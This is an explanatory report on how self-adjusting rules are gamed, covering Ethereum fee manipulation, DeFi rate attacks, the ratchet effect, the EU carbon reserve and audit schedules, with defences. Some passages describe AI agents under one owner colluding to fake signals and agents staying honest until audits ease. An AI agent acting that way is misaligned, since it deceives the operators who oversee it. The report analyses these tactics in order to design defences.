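Suppose a rule sets a price $b$ with step size $d$, and use is at its target. A participant with share $\sigma$ of all activity stays away for one period, which costs it $c$ per unit of activity it gives up. If everyone else carries on as before, use falls short of the target by a fraction $\sigma$, and the price falls by $d\sigma b$. The participant then returns and saves that amount on each unit. If the saving lasts for the equivalent of $n$ full periods, staying away pays when

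$$\sigma\, d\, b\, n > c$$

Suppose the marketplace charges a fee of 1% of the price and updates it hourly with a step size of 1/8, and an hour's delay costs a seller 0.1% of the value of its jobs. For the delay to be profitable, the lower fee must last about 2.7 hours if the seller has 30% of the trade, and 8 hours if it has 10%.

How long the distortion lasts depends on how the other participants respond. If a lower fee attracts more trade, use rises above target and the fee recovers. With an elasticity of $\varepsilon$, the deviation shrinks by a fraction $d\varepsilon$ at each update, so $n$ is $1/(d\varepsilon)$ as long as $d\varepsilon$ is at most 1. The distortion is profitable for the seller with 10% at an elasticity of 0.5, where $n$ is 16, but not at 2, where $n$ is 4. Substituting this $n$ into the condition gives $\sigma b > c\,\varepsilon$, which does not depend on the step size.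 A smaller step makes the shift smaller but slows the recovery by the same factor, so it protects the operator only when something other than the fee's own recovery ends the distortion.

### An empty block to lower the fee

Ethereum picks each block's producer at random, with a probability equal to that producer's share of the staked currency. Users pay the base fee, which the network destroys, plus a tip, which goes to the producer. A producer therefore gains if it can turn some of the base fee into tips.

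Azouvi, Goren and colleagues (2023), in *Base Fee Manipulation In Ethereum's EIP-1559 Transaction Fee Mechanism*, worked out when a block producer profits from manipulating the base fee. Suppose the base fee is 100 and the tip is 4. An honest producer fills its block to the target and earns 4 per unit of computation. A manipulating producer leaves its first block empty and earns nothing, and the base fee drops to 87.5. If the network picks the same producer again, the producer publishes a block of exactly the target size, which keeps the fee low. More users want a place than the block can hold, so they bid up their tips. If users keep half of the old tip as their reward for cooperating, they pay 102 in total, and the producer gets the 14.5 above the base fee.

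The producer's turn continues with probability $p$, its share, after each block. An honest turn therefore earns $\text{tip}/(1-p)$ on average. A manipulated turn earns $p/(1-p)$ times the higher payment, because the first block earns nothing. Manipulation pays if

$$\text{share} > \frac{\text{tip}}{d \times \text{fee} + (1-a)\times\text{tip}}$$

where $a$ is the part of the tip that users keep. In the example this is 4/14.5, or about 28%. The result is sensitive to the size of the tip, as these figures for $a = 0.5$ show:

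| Tip as a fraction of the fee | Step size | Share needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1/20 | 1/8 | 33% |
| 1/25 | 1/8 | 28% |
| 1/36 | 1/8 | 20% |
| 1/25 | 1/16 | 48% |

Azouvi and colleagues describe Ethereum as vulnerable to a producer with 20% of the stake, but that requires a tip of about 1/36 of the fee. With their example tip of 1/25, the threshold stays above 24% even if users keep nothing. The May 2023 version of their paper offers 20% only as an example. In *EIP-7378*, a formal proposal to change Ethereum's fee formula, Goren (2023) puts the typical tip at about 1/20, which implies a threshold of 33%. At the time, one entity held more than 30% of the stake.

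The analysis assumes steady demand, with the same users willing to pay the same prices at every block. Azouvi and colleagues consider this conservative because transactions left out of the empty block could pile up and make the producer's next block worth even more. They also assume that the first honest producer restores the fee completely. This is plausible at the elasticities of 9 to 16 cited for Ethereum, because a 12.5% fee cut would roughly double demand and fill the next block.

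The assumption about users is less reliable. If they kept offering a tip of 4, the producer would give up a block and gain nothing.

Smaller producers may help without any agreement. A second producer whose turn comes while the fee is low can fill its block to the maximum, which earns more now but pushes the fee back up, or stop at the target size and hope to be picked again while the fee is still low. If a full block would earn only 20% more, a producer with a share above about 22% does better by keeping the fee low. If a full block would earn twice as much, the threshold is 58%. The second producer needs a larger share to justify starting a new round of manipulation, about 27% if the first producer has 30% and a full block would earn 20% more.

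A user can also start the manipulation by bribing the current block producer, large or small, to leave the block empty. The bribe only has to replace the tips the producer would have earned from that block. In the example, this is profitable for any user whose transactions fill more than 32% of a target-size block, provided other users are slow to raise their tips.

### What has happened on Ethereum

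Before Ethereum adopted the base fee, Roughgarden (2020) judged in *Transaction Fee Mechanism Design for the Ethereum Blockchain* that it appeared as hard to manipulate as the old auction. The paper's formal analysis covers block producers who care only about the current block. Azouvi and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion by modelling producers who also consider future blocks.

Ethereum producers now know their turns 32 to 62 blocks in advance, so they needn't gamble on being picked again. In the example, a producer that knows it has two blocks in a row can give up 8 in tips to earn 14.5, however small its share of the stake. Its share then affects only how often it gets the chance, which would be about 17 times a day with 5% of the stake and a block every 12 seconds.

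Even so, there is little sign of it. *Does multi-block MEV exist?* (2025) analysed two years of data on the specialised builders who assemble most blocks and pay producers for the right to do so. Builders won fewer consecutive blocks than expected by chance, whereas a widespread strategy of controlling several blocks would produce more. *RANDAO Manipulation in the Presence of MEV* (2026) likewise describes multi-block strategies as "not yet exploited at scale". A direct test would look for empty blocks that a producer publishes just before another of its own turns, which neither study does. Counting empty blocks isn't enough, because Lao, Jiang and colleagues (2023) trace many of them to the immediate rewards of publishing one.

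One likely reason is that a producer who leaves a block empty loses more than the tips. Builders paid producers an average of about 0.05 ether per block, partly for the profit from choosing and ordering transactions, which Azouvi and colleagues don't count. With a base fee of 30 gwei and the target block size in Roughgarden's analysis, a 12.5% cut in the fee is worth about 0.047 ether per block. The gain on one more block wouldn't quite cover the loss on the empty one, so the producer would need at least three blocks in a row. The gain grows with the base fee, so manipulation would become more attractive if demand rose. Goren also ties the danger to demand and describes the present effect on Ethereum as mild.

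### Borrowing to raise an interest rate

The second case concerns lending pools run by software on a blockchain. Lenders deposit a currency, and borrowers draw on it against collateral. The signal is utilization $U$, the share of deposits that borrowers have taken out. Chitra, Erins and Kulkarni (2023), in *Attacks on Dynamic DeFi Interest Rate Curves*, studied pools that set the borrowing rate as $r_t = m_t U_t$ and update the slope $m$ by

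$$m_t = m_{t-1} + d\,(U_t - U^*)$$

The paper calls this proportional control, but the rule adds up the gaps, as an integral rule does. It therefore stops adjusting whenever the gap is zero, even if the slope is in the wrong place.

Their attacker borrows until utilization is twice the target, and the slope jumps. It then deposits money and begins to repay, in proportions that hold utilization exactly at the target. The slope stays where the spike left it, and the attacker collects the higher rate on its deposits until it leaves. If $D$ is the amount borrowed before the attack, $D^*$ the amount that would meet the target, and $\gamma$ the fraction of borrowers' interest that reaches lenders, the attack is supposed to pay when

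$$\gamma > \frac{2D^* - D}{2D^* + D} \qquad\text{and}\qquad n > \frac{3}{\gamma}$$

where $n$ is the number of blocks it lasts. With no previous borrowers, the first condition can't hold, because there is nobody to collect interest from. With borrowing already at the target, $\gamma$ need only exceed a third. A pool that passes on 90% of the interest would then be open to any attack of four blocks or more.

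These conditions are too favourable to the attacker because the revenue formula behind them counts interest on everyone's deposits, not just the attacker's. In a pool with deposits of 100, loans of 50 and a target utilization of 50%, suppose a newcomer borrows the other 50, then deposits 100 to bring utilization back to 50%. The newcomer pays interest on 50 and, because half of its deposit is out on loan, earns interest on 50 at most, so it can't profit. The extra interest from the original borrowers goes to the original lenders.

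The manipulation is profitable for a lender who already has a large deposit. Suppose one lender owns 40 of the 100 deposited, the slope is 0.10, the step size is 0.1, and all interest goes to lenders. The borrowing rate is 5%. The lender borrows the idle 50 for one block, which raises the slope to 0.15, and repays it in the next. Utilization returns to 50%, the gap is zero, and the rate stays at 7.5%. The lender now earns 1.5 a year instead of 1.0, and the extra income covers the cost of the loan within about five blocks. Chitra and colleagues note that an existing deposit makes the attack more profitable.

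All of this assumes that nobody else reacts. If some borrowers left at 7.5%, utilization would fall below the target and the rule would lower the rate. Chitra and colleagues chose the assumption as the worst case but think it is often true, because many users of these pools ignore rate changes. In *AgileRate*, Bastankhah, Nadkarni and colleagues (2024) designed a controller that estimates supply and demand by recursive least squares. They found that participants could move an adaptive rate without limit if other users did not respond to it.

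### Adaptive lending rates in use

Morpho, a large lending platform, uses a formula to adjust its borrowing rate. According to Morpho's *Introducing the AdaptiveCurveIRM*, the formula is designed to keep utilization close to 90%, and nobody can change it after launch. The rate rises steeply above 90%, and the whole curve keeps shifting upward while utilization stays there. A proposal on the platform's forum, *A modified IRM for Morpho markets*, objects that this keeps the rate always close to a sharp increase. With deposits of 100 and loans of 90, a lender who withdraws 5 pushes utilization to 94.7%. Distorting the signal costs the lender little, because they give up only the interest on those 5.

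Some borrowers believe that lenders have done this. In *A Call for Transparency in the Vault “PT-USD0+±27MAR2025 / USDC”*, a forum user accuses the managers who allocate lenders' money of withdrawing it from one market to squeeze borrowers, some of whom faced annual costs as high as 2,000%. The spike lasted up to 30 hours. A manager replied that the collateral had become too hard to sell in an emergency and that it had cut its allocation to $20 million to protect lenders. The accusation remains unproven, and utilization data can't confirm or refute it, because a withdrawal changes utilization in the same way whatever its motive.

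Stronger evidence comes from cases where people distorted the signal without caring about the rate. In *When the Peg Breaks*, Li and Xu (2026) studied digital coins that failed to keep their intended constant value, such as one dollar. Many lending markets still valued these coins at the full amount, so people bought them cheaply or created them without backing, borrowed real money against them, and never repaid it. Utilization went to 100%, which would lead an adaptive rule to raise the rate.

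In nine markets the rate reached its cap of 800% a year, at which a debt doubles about every month. Li and Xu measured one market in the collapse of a coin called xUSD. It used a fixed curve, and its rate peaked at 56%. Higher rates could not get borrowers who had already walked away to repay, but honest borrowers in the same pools had to pay them. By September 2026, the abandoned loans from three of these collapses carried $1.21 billion of interest that nobody will pay. The original losses came from a fixed parameter, the coin's official price, so keeping a parameter constant does not in itself protect against losses.

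### One operator, many agents

Whether false signals are profitable depends on the share that one decision-maker controls, so Azouvi and colleagues treat cooperating producers as a single larger one. Similarly, thirty AI agents with 1% of a marketplace each act as one participant with 30% if they all follow the same owner's instructions. An operator that checks the agents one at a time would find none large enough to be a concern.

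Agents with a common owner can also trade with one another to produce a false signal. Suppose the marketplace handles 10,000 jobs a week, 5% of them misreported. A seller who wants fewer audits has its agents order 2,500 one-dollar jobs from one another and report them honestly. Misreporting falls to 4% of all jobs, and the weekly formula sets the audit rate half a percentage point lower than it otherwise would. The owner keeps all the money except the 1% fee, which comes to $25. If the seller did this for ten weeks and other sellers behaved as before, the audit rate would be five points lower, at a total cost of $250. Weighting each job by its value would make this trick much more expensive.

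These examples are inferences from how the rules work. The closest theory about learning agents is in Kolumbus and Nisan's *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (2021). They gave each user one agent and asked whether users should tell it the truth. In one of their examples, two firms' agents learn how much to produce, and each firm's true cost is 1/2 per unit. If both firms are truthful, each earns 1/36. If one tells its agent that the cost is only 3/8, its agent produces more, the rival's agent learns to produce less, and the first firm's profit rises to 1/32. When both firms understate their costs, they end up with 1/50 each.

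The agent in this example sincerely pursues the goal its owner gave it, so an operator that inspected its reasoning for signs of manipulation would find none. A planner that learns from agents' behaviour is in a similar position to the rival's agent, although Kolumbus and Nisan did not study planners.

### Defences and their costs

Each defence works against a particular kind of distortion, and honest participants bear part of the cost.

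| Defence | Attack it answers | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging with fading weights | A brief distortion, such as one empty block | Slower response to real changes |
| Minimum holding period | Borrowing for a few blocks to move a rate | Honest users can't leave when they need to |
| Cap on new deposits after a jump in the rate | Depositing to collect a rate that one's own loan raised | Turns away deposits when the pool needs them |
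| Identity checks or a deposit per agent | Many agents under one owner | Less privacy, and a barrier to small or new participants |
| Discounting outliers | Sudden, implausible changes in supply or demand | Ignores some real emergencies |

Only some kinds of averaging help. Azouvi and colleagues conclude that the problem would get worse if Ethereum used the plain average of the last two blocks. An empty block would cut the fee by 6.25% instead of 12.5%, but even a full block after it would only cancel it out in the average, so the fee would stay low for a second block. The producer would get two smaller opportunities instead of one large one.

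One proposal is to give blocks weights that shrink geometrically with age. If each block counts half as much as the one after it, an empty block lowers a fee of 100 to 93.75, and a full block then raises it to 96.7. In simulations with 10,000 runs per setting, this weighting made manipulation much harder to profit from. It adds only a small delay, as a run of full blocks would double the fee in seven blocks instead of six. Halving the step size would raise the necessary share to 48%, but doubling the fee would then take twelve blocks.

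These weights also make the fee more stable. They raise the limit on $d\varepsilon$ from 2 to 6 when participants respond immediately, whereas a plain average never raises it. Goren submitted the change to Ethereum's developers in July 2023, and the proposal is now marked "Stagnant".

For lending pools, Chitra and colleagues recommend adding a term that depends on past utilization, so that an attacker must keep up the distortion for the whole period the term covers. They also suggest minimum holding periods, which give other users time to react. With an integral rule, though, a holding period could backfire, because a loan that can't be repaid for a day would keep utilization high all day, and the rate would climb at every update unless capped. Chitra and colleagues concede that all their remedies leave more money idle or make the pool less rewarding for honest users.

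Deposits help against multiple identities only if they grow with influence. Ethereum picks block producers in proportion to their stake, so splitting one large stake among a hundred identities gains nothing, because the condition for profit depends on the owner's total share, which stays the same. A flat deposit per agent would make it expensive to run many tiny agents but would do little to deter an owner with a few big ones.

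Bastankhah and colleagues suggest discounting outliers with a version of least squares that filters out improbable patterns of supply and demand. This could also filter out real changes, such as the surge in demand during Ethereum's August 2021 sale of digital collectibles, which would have looked improbable. A manipulator could also avoid the filter by moving the signal a little at a time. Bastankhah and colleagues also suggest making users more responsive to the interest rate, possibly through markets for trading interest-rate risk, because manipulation lasts longest when nobody else reacts.

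Berger and colleagues assume that users will time their activity as cleverly as possible. They prove that the cheapest way to exceed a fee rule's target over a long period is usually to wait until the fee is at its minimum, use exactly the target amount for as long as possible, and then use all the excess in one burst at the end. For example, the slower of Robinhood Chain's two backlogs has a target of 10 million units of computation a second. If that backlog alone set the fee and users wanted to average 11 million for 30 days, spreading the excess evenly would cost about 3,630 ether in fees, while saving it for the last four hours would cost about 860.

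The designer must then make even the cheapest pattern unaffordable. Berger and colleagues choose a sum that nobody could plausibly spend and, for each possible target, calculate the gentlest fee response that would make overuse cost at least that much. A lower target permits a gentler response, but honest users then start paying more than the minimum at a lower level of traffic. The guarantee doesn't depend on an estimate of elasticity, so it holds even if the users are thousands of agents with one owner.

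## How participants hold back or act early to shape later rules

When one owner's agents trade junk jobs with each other, they mislead the operator about the marketplace. A participant can also influence a parameter without faking anything. For example, a seller might complete fewer jobs this year because a good year would raise its quota for the next. Checking the data won't reveal a problem because the operator's count of those jobs is correct, but the count understates how much the seller could do.

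### When good work raises the quota

The classic case is Soviet planning, where a factory that met or exceeded its plan got a higher target for later years, which gave its manager less reason to do well in the current one (Bhaskar, *The Ratchet Effect Re-examined*). Economists call the resulting loss of effort the ratchet effect. Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, modelled a firm that weighs the reward for good results today against the tougher targets that follow.

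A two-year example shows its size. Suppose the marketplace gives each seller a yearly quota $Q$, pays $1 for every job above it and charges $1 for every job below it. Completing $q$ jobs costs the seller $q^2/200$ dollars in effort, so with a constant quota it would complete 100. The operator instead updates the quota from the seller's own record:

$$Q_2 = Q_1 + \lambda\,(q_1 - Q_1)$$

Let the seller's discount factor be 0.9, which means that a dollar next year is worth 90 cents today. One more job this year earns $1 but raises next year's quota by $\lambda$ jobs, at a present cost of $0.9\lambda$ dollars. The seller's best choice for the first year is therefore

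$$q_1 = 100\,(1 - 0.9\lambda)$$

If $\lambda$ is 1, so that this year's output becomes next year's quota, the seller completes only 10 jobs in the first year. In the second year it always completes 100, because no later quota depends on its output. With a starting quota of 20, this plan has a present value of $25.50, while completing 100 jobs in both years has a present value of -$15.

If the arrangement has no final year, an extra job raises every later quota as well, by amounts that shrink over time. With discount factor $\delta$, the seller then completes the same number every year:

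$$q = 100\cdot\frac{1-\delta}{1-\delta+\delta\lambda}$$

| Adjustment $\lambda$ | Jobs in the first of two years | Jobs every year, with no final year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 55 | 18 |
| 0.1 | 91 | 53 |
| 0 (a promise not to adjust) | 100 | 100 |

Slower adjustment restores effort, but restores much less when the seller expects to stay. The speed needed also depends on how often the operator updates the quota. A seller that values next year at 0.9 of this year values next week at about 0.998 of this week. Even if the quota moved by only 1% of the gap each week, that seller would do 17% of the work it would do under a constant quota.

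The last row assumes that sellers believe the promise. In *Planning under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*, Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole (1985) studied a planner that can't commit to how it will revise the scheme. Once a firm has shown what it can do, the planner will want to use that information, so a firm that foresees this underproduces from the start. In *The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts*, Laffont and Tirole (1985) studied a related model in which a regulator updates its scheme after one period. They proved that no first-period scheme gets every type of agent to reveal its ability, because some of the more able agents produce the same results as the less able.

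A published formula at least lets sellers work out how much a good year will cost them. If staff can override it whenever a seller does unexpectedly well, sellers face the same problem as with the planner that can't commit.

People hold back in experiments too, but much less when they can go elsewhere. *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2011) tested workers whose employers could respond to high output by demanding more or cutting pay. Ratchet effects were substantial without labour market competition but almost disappeared with it, whether conditions favoured the firms or the workers. A marketplace whose sellers could easily move to a rival might therefore see less holding back than the table suggests, but a tax authority or a dominant platform could not count on this.

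### Estimates that depend on the rule

Holding back also spoils the data that an operator would use to improve the rule. Suppose the operator has used $\lambda = 0.5$ for years, and its sellers have averaged 18 jobs a year each. If it estimates their capacity from these records, more years of data will make the estimate more precise but no closer to the true figure of 100. If the operator now cuts $\lambda$ to 0.1, output rises to 53. An analyst who didn't know why might conclude that sellers had become three times as productive and that quotas could safely rise faster. The operator would then raise $\lambda$ again, and output would fall back.

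In 1976, the economist Robert Lucas made the general argument, now known as the Lucas critique, about the statistical models that governments used to compare economic policies. The equations in those models described how people had behaved under past policy, which depended partly on what they expected policy to be. A new policy changes those expectations, so the old equations may no longer hold. For instance, firms may rush to invest during a tax credit they expect to end soon, but respond far less to the same credit if they think it is permanent.

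It applies especially to a regulator that keeps re-estimating how its population behaves. Each estimate describes behaviour under the rule in force when the data came in, but the regulator uses it to choose a different rule. Re-estimating more often shortens the time for which an estimate is out of date, and under some conditions the process settles, but where it settles still reflects what participants expect the regulator to do with their data.

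Small deliberate experiments, which help against other estimation errors, can miss this one entirely. If the operator raised the quota for a random half of its sellers and left $\lambda$ alone, both halves would go on completing 18 jobs, because effort in this model depends only on how the quota changes, not on its level. To detect the error, the operator would have to put the two groups under different update rules, tell them so, and wait until they believed it.

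The error can also make a weak rule look strong. Under the marketplace's weekly audit formula, misreporting this week raises the audit rate next week, which gives a seller with a large share of the trade an extra reason to be honest. Suppose misreporting has settled at 2% with audits at 13%. If the operator concludes that 13% is enough and fixes the rate there, the seller loses that extra reason, and misreporting may rise even though the audit rate has not changed.

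### Europe's carbon market

The largest real case is the European Union's Emissions Trading System. Power plants, factories, airlines and shipping companies must hand in one allowance for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. They get allowances free or buy them at auction, and can trade them or bank unused ones for later years. After the economic slowdown of 2008, the stock of banked allowances grew very large and the price fell, so the EU created the Market Stability Reserve, which has operated since 2019.

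In the terms used here, the signal is the number of allowances in circulation, the target is a range of 400 to 833 million, and the parameter is the number that governments auction. The European Commission's *Publication of the total number of allowances in circulation in 2025* (2026) sets out the current formula:

| Allowances in circulation | What the reserve does over the following 12 months |
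|---|---|
| Above 1,096 million | Takes in 24% of the number in circulation |
| 833 to 1,096 million | Takes in everything above 833 million |
| 400 to 833 million | Nothing |
| Below 400 million | Releases 100 million for auction |

The reserve takes its allowances from future auctions, not from companies' holdings. Since 2023 it has also cancelled whatever it holds above a threshold, recently 400 million. The total amount that companies may ever emit therefore depends on how many allowances they bank.

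Gerlagh, Heijmans and Rosendahl (2021), in *An endogenous emissions cap produces a green paradox*, showed that a climate policy can backfire when the emissions cap depends on how many allowances are banked. In a simple example with two periods and no interest, emissions respond equally to the price in both periods, and the reserve cancels half an allowance for every extra allowance banked. A government announces a policy, such as closing coal plants, that will remove 3 tonnes of demand in the second period.

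1. Allowances will be worth less later, so companies have less reason to save them and the price falls today as well.
2. At the lower price, companies emit 2 tonnes more in the first period and bank 2 fewer allowances.
3. The reserve therefore cancels 1 allowance fewer.
4. The second period has 2 fewer banked allowances but 1 more from auctions, so emissions there fall by only 1 tonne.

Total emissions rise by 1 tonne. If the same policy takes effect in the first period, companies emit 2 tonnes less then and 1 tonne more later, so the total falls by 1 tonne. Without the reserve, either policy would only shift emissions from one period to the other.

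In general, let $c$ be the fraction of an allowance that the reserve cancels for each extra one banked, and $g$ a measure of how hard it is to cut emissions now compared with later. Removing one tonne of demand changes total emissions by

$$-\frac{c\,g}{g+1-c}\ \text{ if it happens now,} \qquad +\frac{c}{g+1-c}\ \text{ if it happens later and companies expect it.}$$

Both effects grow with $c$, so a reserve that makes early cuts more effective also makes announced future cuts more harmful.

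Gerlagh and colleagues then built a year-by-year model of the market from 2019 to 2066. They fitted it to a price of €21 in 2019 with the reserve and €7.50 without it. In the model, if a government announces and makes a cut of 1 million tonnes in 2020, total emissions fall by 0.97 million tonnes. If it announces the cut in 2020 but makes it in 2048 or later, total emissions rise by 0.86 million tonnes. The increase is smaller when the government announces the cut later, because companies have fewer years to run down their banked allowances before the cut.

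Companies in this model respond to the price without trying to influence the reserve. The reserve still adjusts wrongly, because the number of allowances in circulation doesn't show why companies bank as many as they do. A large bank of allowances can mean that demand is weak today, in which case cancelling allowances makes sense, or that companies expect allowances to be scarce later. A small bank can mean that they expect plenty.

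### How far to believe the result

The model's weakest assumption is that companies know the whole future of the market, which Gerlagh and colleagues admit is a strong assumption. A factory manager who plans five years ahead will not change this year's banking because of a policy for 2048. The mechanism still works with less foresight, but the 0.86 would be smaller.

The result also does little to weaken the case for the reserve. In the same model, the reserve cancels 6.9 billion allowances, which lowers emissions compared with a market without cancellation. Policies that take effect soon after their announcement still work, though less well as the years go by. The harm comes from combining the reserve with policies that governments announce long in advance, such as the European Green Deal.

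Governments can avoid it by cutting the supply of allowances when they announce the policy. Germany has done something like this on a small scale. According to the European Commission, it voluntarily cancelled 514,000 allowances instead of auctioning them, to account for plants that had closed. But adjusting supply by hand could lead to the political fights that the EU set up the reserve to avoid.

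Gerlagh and colleagues would prefer the reserve to respond to the price. The price falls when demand drops and also when companies expect it to drop, so a rule that cancelled more allowances at lower prices would adjust supply in the right direction in both cases. They think the EU avoided this because regulating prices is politically sensitive.

They also criticised the thresholds. Under the rules of 2018, the reserve took in no allowances when the number in circulation was just under 833 million, and about 200 million when it was just over. As a result, their model had three possible starting prices, €21.0, €21.3 and €21.4, and total cancellations differed by nearly 200 million tonnes between the lowest and the highest. Which price emerged would depend only on what companies expected one another to do. A large company could buy enough allowances to push the market over a threshold, then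 sell at the higher price that followed.

### The reserve's rules in 2026

The EU has since removed the jump at 833 million, so the reserve now takes in almost nothing just above that threshold, as the table above shows. But between 833 million and 1,096 million, withdrawals now rise more steeply with banking. Each additional banked allowance causes one more allowance to be withdrawn the next year, whereas the old formula would have withdrawn about a quarter of it that year and part of the remainder each year after.

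At the end of 2025, 1,023 million allowances were in circulation, the first count to fall within this band. The reserve will therefore take in 190 million between September 2026 and August 2027, 85 million fewer than the year before (Carbon Pulse, *EU’s Market Stability Reserve to withdraw another 190.5 mln allowances from ETS*, 2026).

The cancellation rule is changing too. In April 2026 the Commission proposed to stop cancelling allowances and keep them as a buffer. In October the Council and the European Parliament agreed to keep cancellation but raise the threshold from 400 to 700 million, according to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens carbon market rules but keeps controversial invalidation tool* (2026). The same article reports more than 3 billion cancellations so far. Parliament approved the deal on 24 November by 403 votes to 78, with 146 abstentions, according to Votemap's *A higher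 threshold for cancelling allowances in the ETS reserve*. The Council had already committed to endorsing that text, which takes effect three days after its official publication.

Based on the published intake figures, the reserve should hold about 647 million allowances on 1 January 2027. The old threshold would cancel 247 million of them, while the new threshold of 700 million would cancel none. But if intake continues as scheduled, the reserve will pass 700 million during 2027, and every allowance it takes in after that will again be due for cancellation. The higher threshold therefore postpones the paradox but does not remove its cause. The Commission's original plan would have gone further, but it would also have eliminated the extra effect of early cuts.

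A wider reform, proposed in July 2026, would lower the maximum intake rate to 12% from 2028 and shrink the thresholds by 4% a year from 2029. It would also smooth the remaining jump, so that releases grow gradually as the number of allowances in circulation falls from 400 to 300 million. In *Out of balance*, Graichen, Gores and colleagues (2026) expect the lower rate to matter little, because they project a surplus that stays mostly below the level where the rate applies, with more than 600 million allowances in circulation up to 2040. All of this makes the 2021 estimate of 0.86 a poor forecast for today's market, but its direction should hold as long as the reserve keeps taking in and cancelling allowances in the years before an announced cut.

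### Honest until the audits stop

Suppose the marketplace gives every seller its own audit rate. The rate starts at 20%, falls to 5% after ten weeks without a failed audit, and returns to 20% after a failure. A seller delivers one large job a week and can save $100 by misreporting it. A failed audit costs the seller $800, so misreporting pays whenever the audit rate is below 12.5%.

The profitable plan is to report honestly for ten weeks and then misreport every job until an audit catches one, which takes 20 weeks on average. Each round brings in $2,000 and costs $800. An auditor who rechecked the jobs from the first ten weeks would find nothing wrong, because the good conduct was real. SWARM's scripted agent that does good work until its score recovers follows the same pattern, but here the owner could produce it just by giving its agent new instructions in week eleven.

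The operator will also underestimate how often the seller misreports. An average 30-week round has two audits during the ten honest weeks and one during the 20 dishonest weeks. Only one audit in three finds misreporting, although the seller misreports two jobs in three, because most audits fall in the honest weeks. An operator can correct for this by weighting each audit by one over the audit rate at the time. The two audits at 20% then represent ten jobs and the one at 5% represents 20, which gives the correct estimate of two in three. A self-tuning rule that uses the unweighted share would rely on an estimate that is too low.

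### Floors, look-back penalties and peer standards

The most direct remedy is a minimum audit rate. In the example, a floor of 13% makes misreporting unprofitable in every week, so a clean record no longer lets a seller cheat profitably. This floor requires 30% more audits than the seller received on average over its cycle, and sellers who would have been honest at 5% face more than twice as many. The operator must also know roughly how much a seller can gain by cheating. If some jobs offer a gain of $150, the floor has to be nearly 19%. Raising the penalty allows a lower floor, but only if a seller can't abandon its account and open another to avoid paying.

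Retroactive penalties reduce the reward for waiting. Suppose a seller that fails an audit must also repay the $100 from every earlier job that it misreported. After 12 undetected weeks, one more misreported job brings in $100 and carries a 5% risk of losing $2,000, so continuing is no longer worthwhile. This limits how long the seller cheats but doesn't stop it from starting, because a seller that stops cheating after 12 weeks never fails an audit and keeps the money. To catch such sellers, the operator also has to audit some old jobs at random. This requires more audits and works only for jobs that leave something to check, such as a translation but not an unrecorded negotiation.

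The operator can base each seller's quota on its peers' output. Lazear and Rosen (1981) analysed a pure form of this, in which contestants earn prizes fixed in advance according to their rank. If a seller's own record has no effect on its quota, the ratchet disappears and the seller goes back to 100 jobs. Even a plain average that includes the seller helps a good deal. With 20 equal sellers, $\lambda$ at 0.5 and no final year, each seller's output rises from 18 to 96 jobs, because the quota increase caused by its extra work is spread equally across all 20 sellers.

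Common ownership partly undoes this. An owner of 30% of the agents in a peer group bears 30% of any increase in the standard, so its agents would each complete about 75 jobs. To prevent this, the operator would need to exclude from each agent's peer group all other agents with the same owner, which requires knowing who owns them. Peers must also do comparable work, or a seller of difficult translations will fail to meet a standard set by sellers of easy ones.

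Peer standards are less suitable for audits. If the audit rate depended only on other sellers' conduct, a seller could no longer earn a low rate by behaving well for ten weeks, but it could still get one when the other sellers behaved well. At a 5% audit rate, it would have the same reason to misreport as before, so an operator that uses peers to set audit rates still needs the floor.

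## Testing a self-adjusting rule against a fixed one

A minimum audit rate, a deposit for each agent and smaller adjustment steps all limit the damage a self-adjusting rule can do, but they also limit what it can achieve. An operator therefore needs to test whether the rule still does better than a fixed one. The result depends heavily on which fixed rule the operator chooses for the comparison.

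### Three fixed rules to beat

For the marketplace's audit rate, a fair test needs at least three opponents:

| Fixed rule | Example | What beating it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned constant | 10%, the launch setting | The launch setting was wrong |
| Best constant in hindsight | Whichever constant did best over the whole run, say 13% | Changing the rate over time was worth something |
| Fixed formula | 10% plus half of the latest gap | Remembering past gaps was worth something |

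If a self-adjusting rule beats only its own launch setting, that is weak evidence for self-adjustment, because the operator could get the same benefit by tuning the rate once and leaving it fixed. A better-tuned Saez formula may have reduced the AI Economist's lead. SWARM's moving acceptance threshold did better than fixed ones, but that is also weak evidence unless somebody had first searched for the best fixed threshold.

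Some experiments don't include a fixed rule for comparison. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) let communities of five language-model agents that shared a simulated fishery write, test and vote on their own laws. When fish were plentiful, 75% of these communities survived without anyone starving, compared with 52.5% of communities without laws. When the fishery could not feed everyone, the shares were only 2.5% and 0%. The result supports having rules, but it doesn't show that rules agents keep revising work better than a sensible fixed catch limit.

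The usual measure of performance against the best constant is regret:

$$\text{regret} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} c_t(p_t) \;-\; \min_p \sum_{t=1}^{T} c_t(p)$$

Here $c_t(p)$ is the cost in period $t$ when the parameter is $p$. *A Curationary Tale* (2025) proposes regret as a way to compare the pricing rules of lending platforms such as Aave, whose curves are fixed, and Morpho. A self-tuning rule can have negative regret only if the right parameter changes over time. If the right audit rate is 13% all year, for example, the rule can at best keep its losses small while it finds that rate.

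Because of the Lucas critique, an operator can't calculate the second sum from old records. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) uses the term "train-test-deploy gap" for the difference between a policy's performance on historical data and its performance once others respond to it. The operator therefore needs a separate run for each constant, with agents free to react. The operator should also choose the step size on one set of runs and test it on another, because only the hindsight rule may be chosen using the results it is tested on.

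### Crossing rules with agents

Garrone (2025), in *An Adaptive, Data-Integrated Agent-Based Modeling Framework for Explainable and Contestable Policy Design*, proposes running all four combinations of fixed or adaptive rules with fixed or adaptive agents. The paper offers a design and no results, but invented figures for misreporting show why all four matter:

| | Agents that don't learn | Agents that learn |
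|---|---|---|
| Fixed audit rate | 4% | 6% |
| Self-tuning audit rate | 2.5% | 6.5% |

The self-tuning rule cuts misreporting by 1.5 points with scripted agents but raises it by half a point with learning agents. A developer who tested only on scripted agents, which most of SWARM's scenarios use, would adopt a rule that increases misreporting among learning agents.

Garrone also suggests using agents that form beliefs about how a parameter will change and act on the pattern of past changes. Such agents could show the ratchet effect, which agents that react only to the current audit rate would never show.

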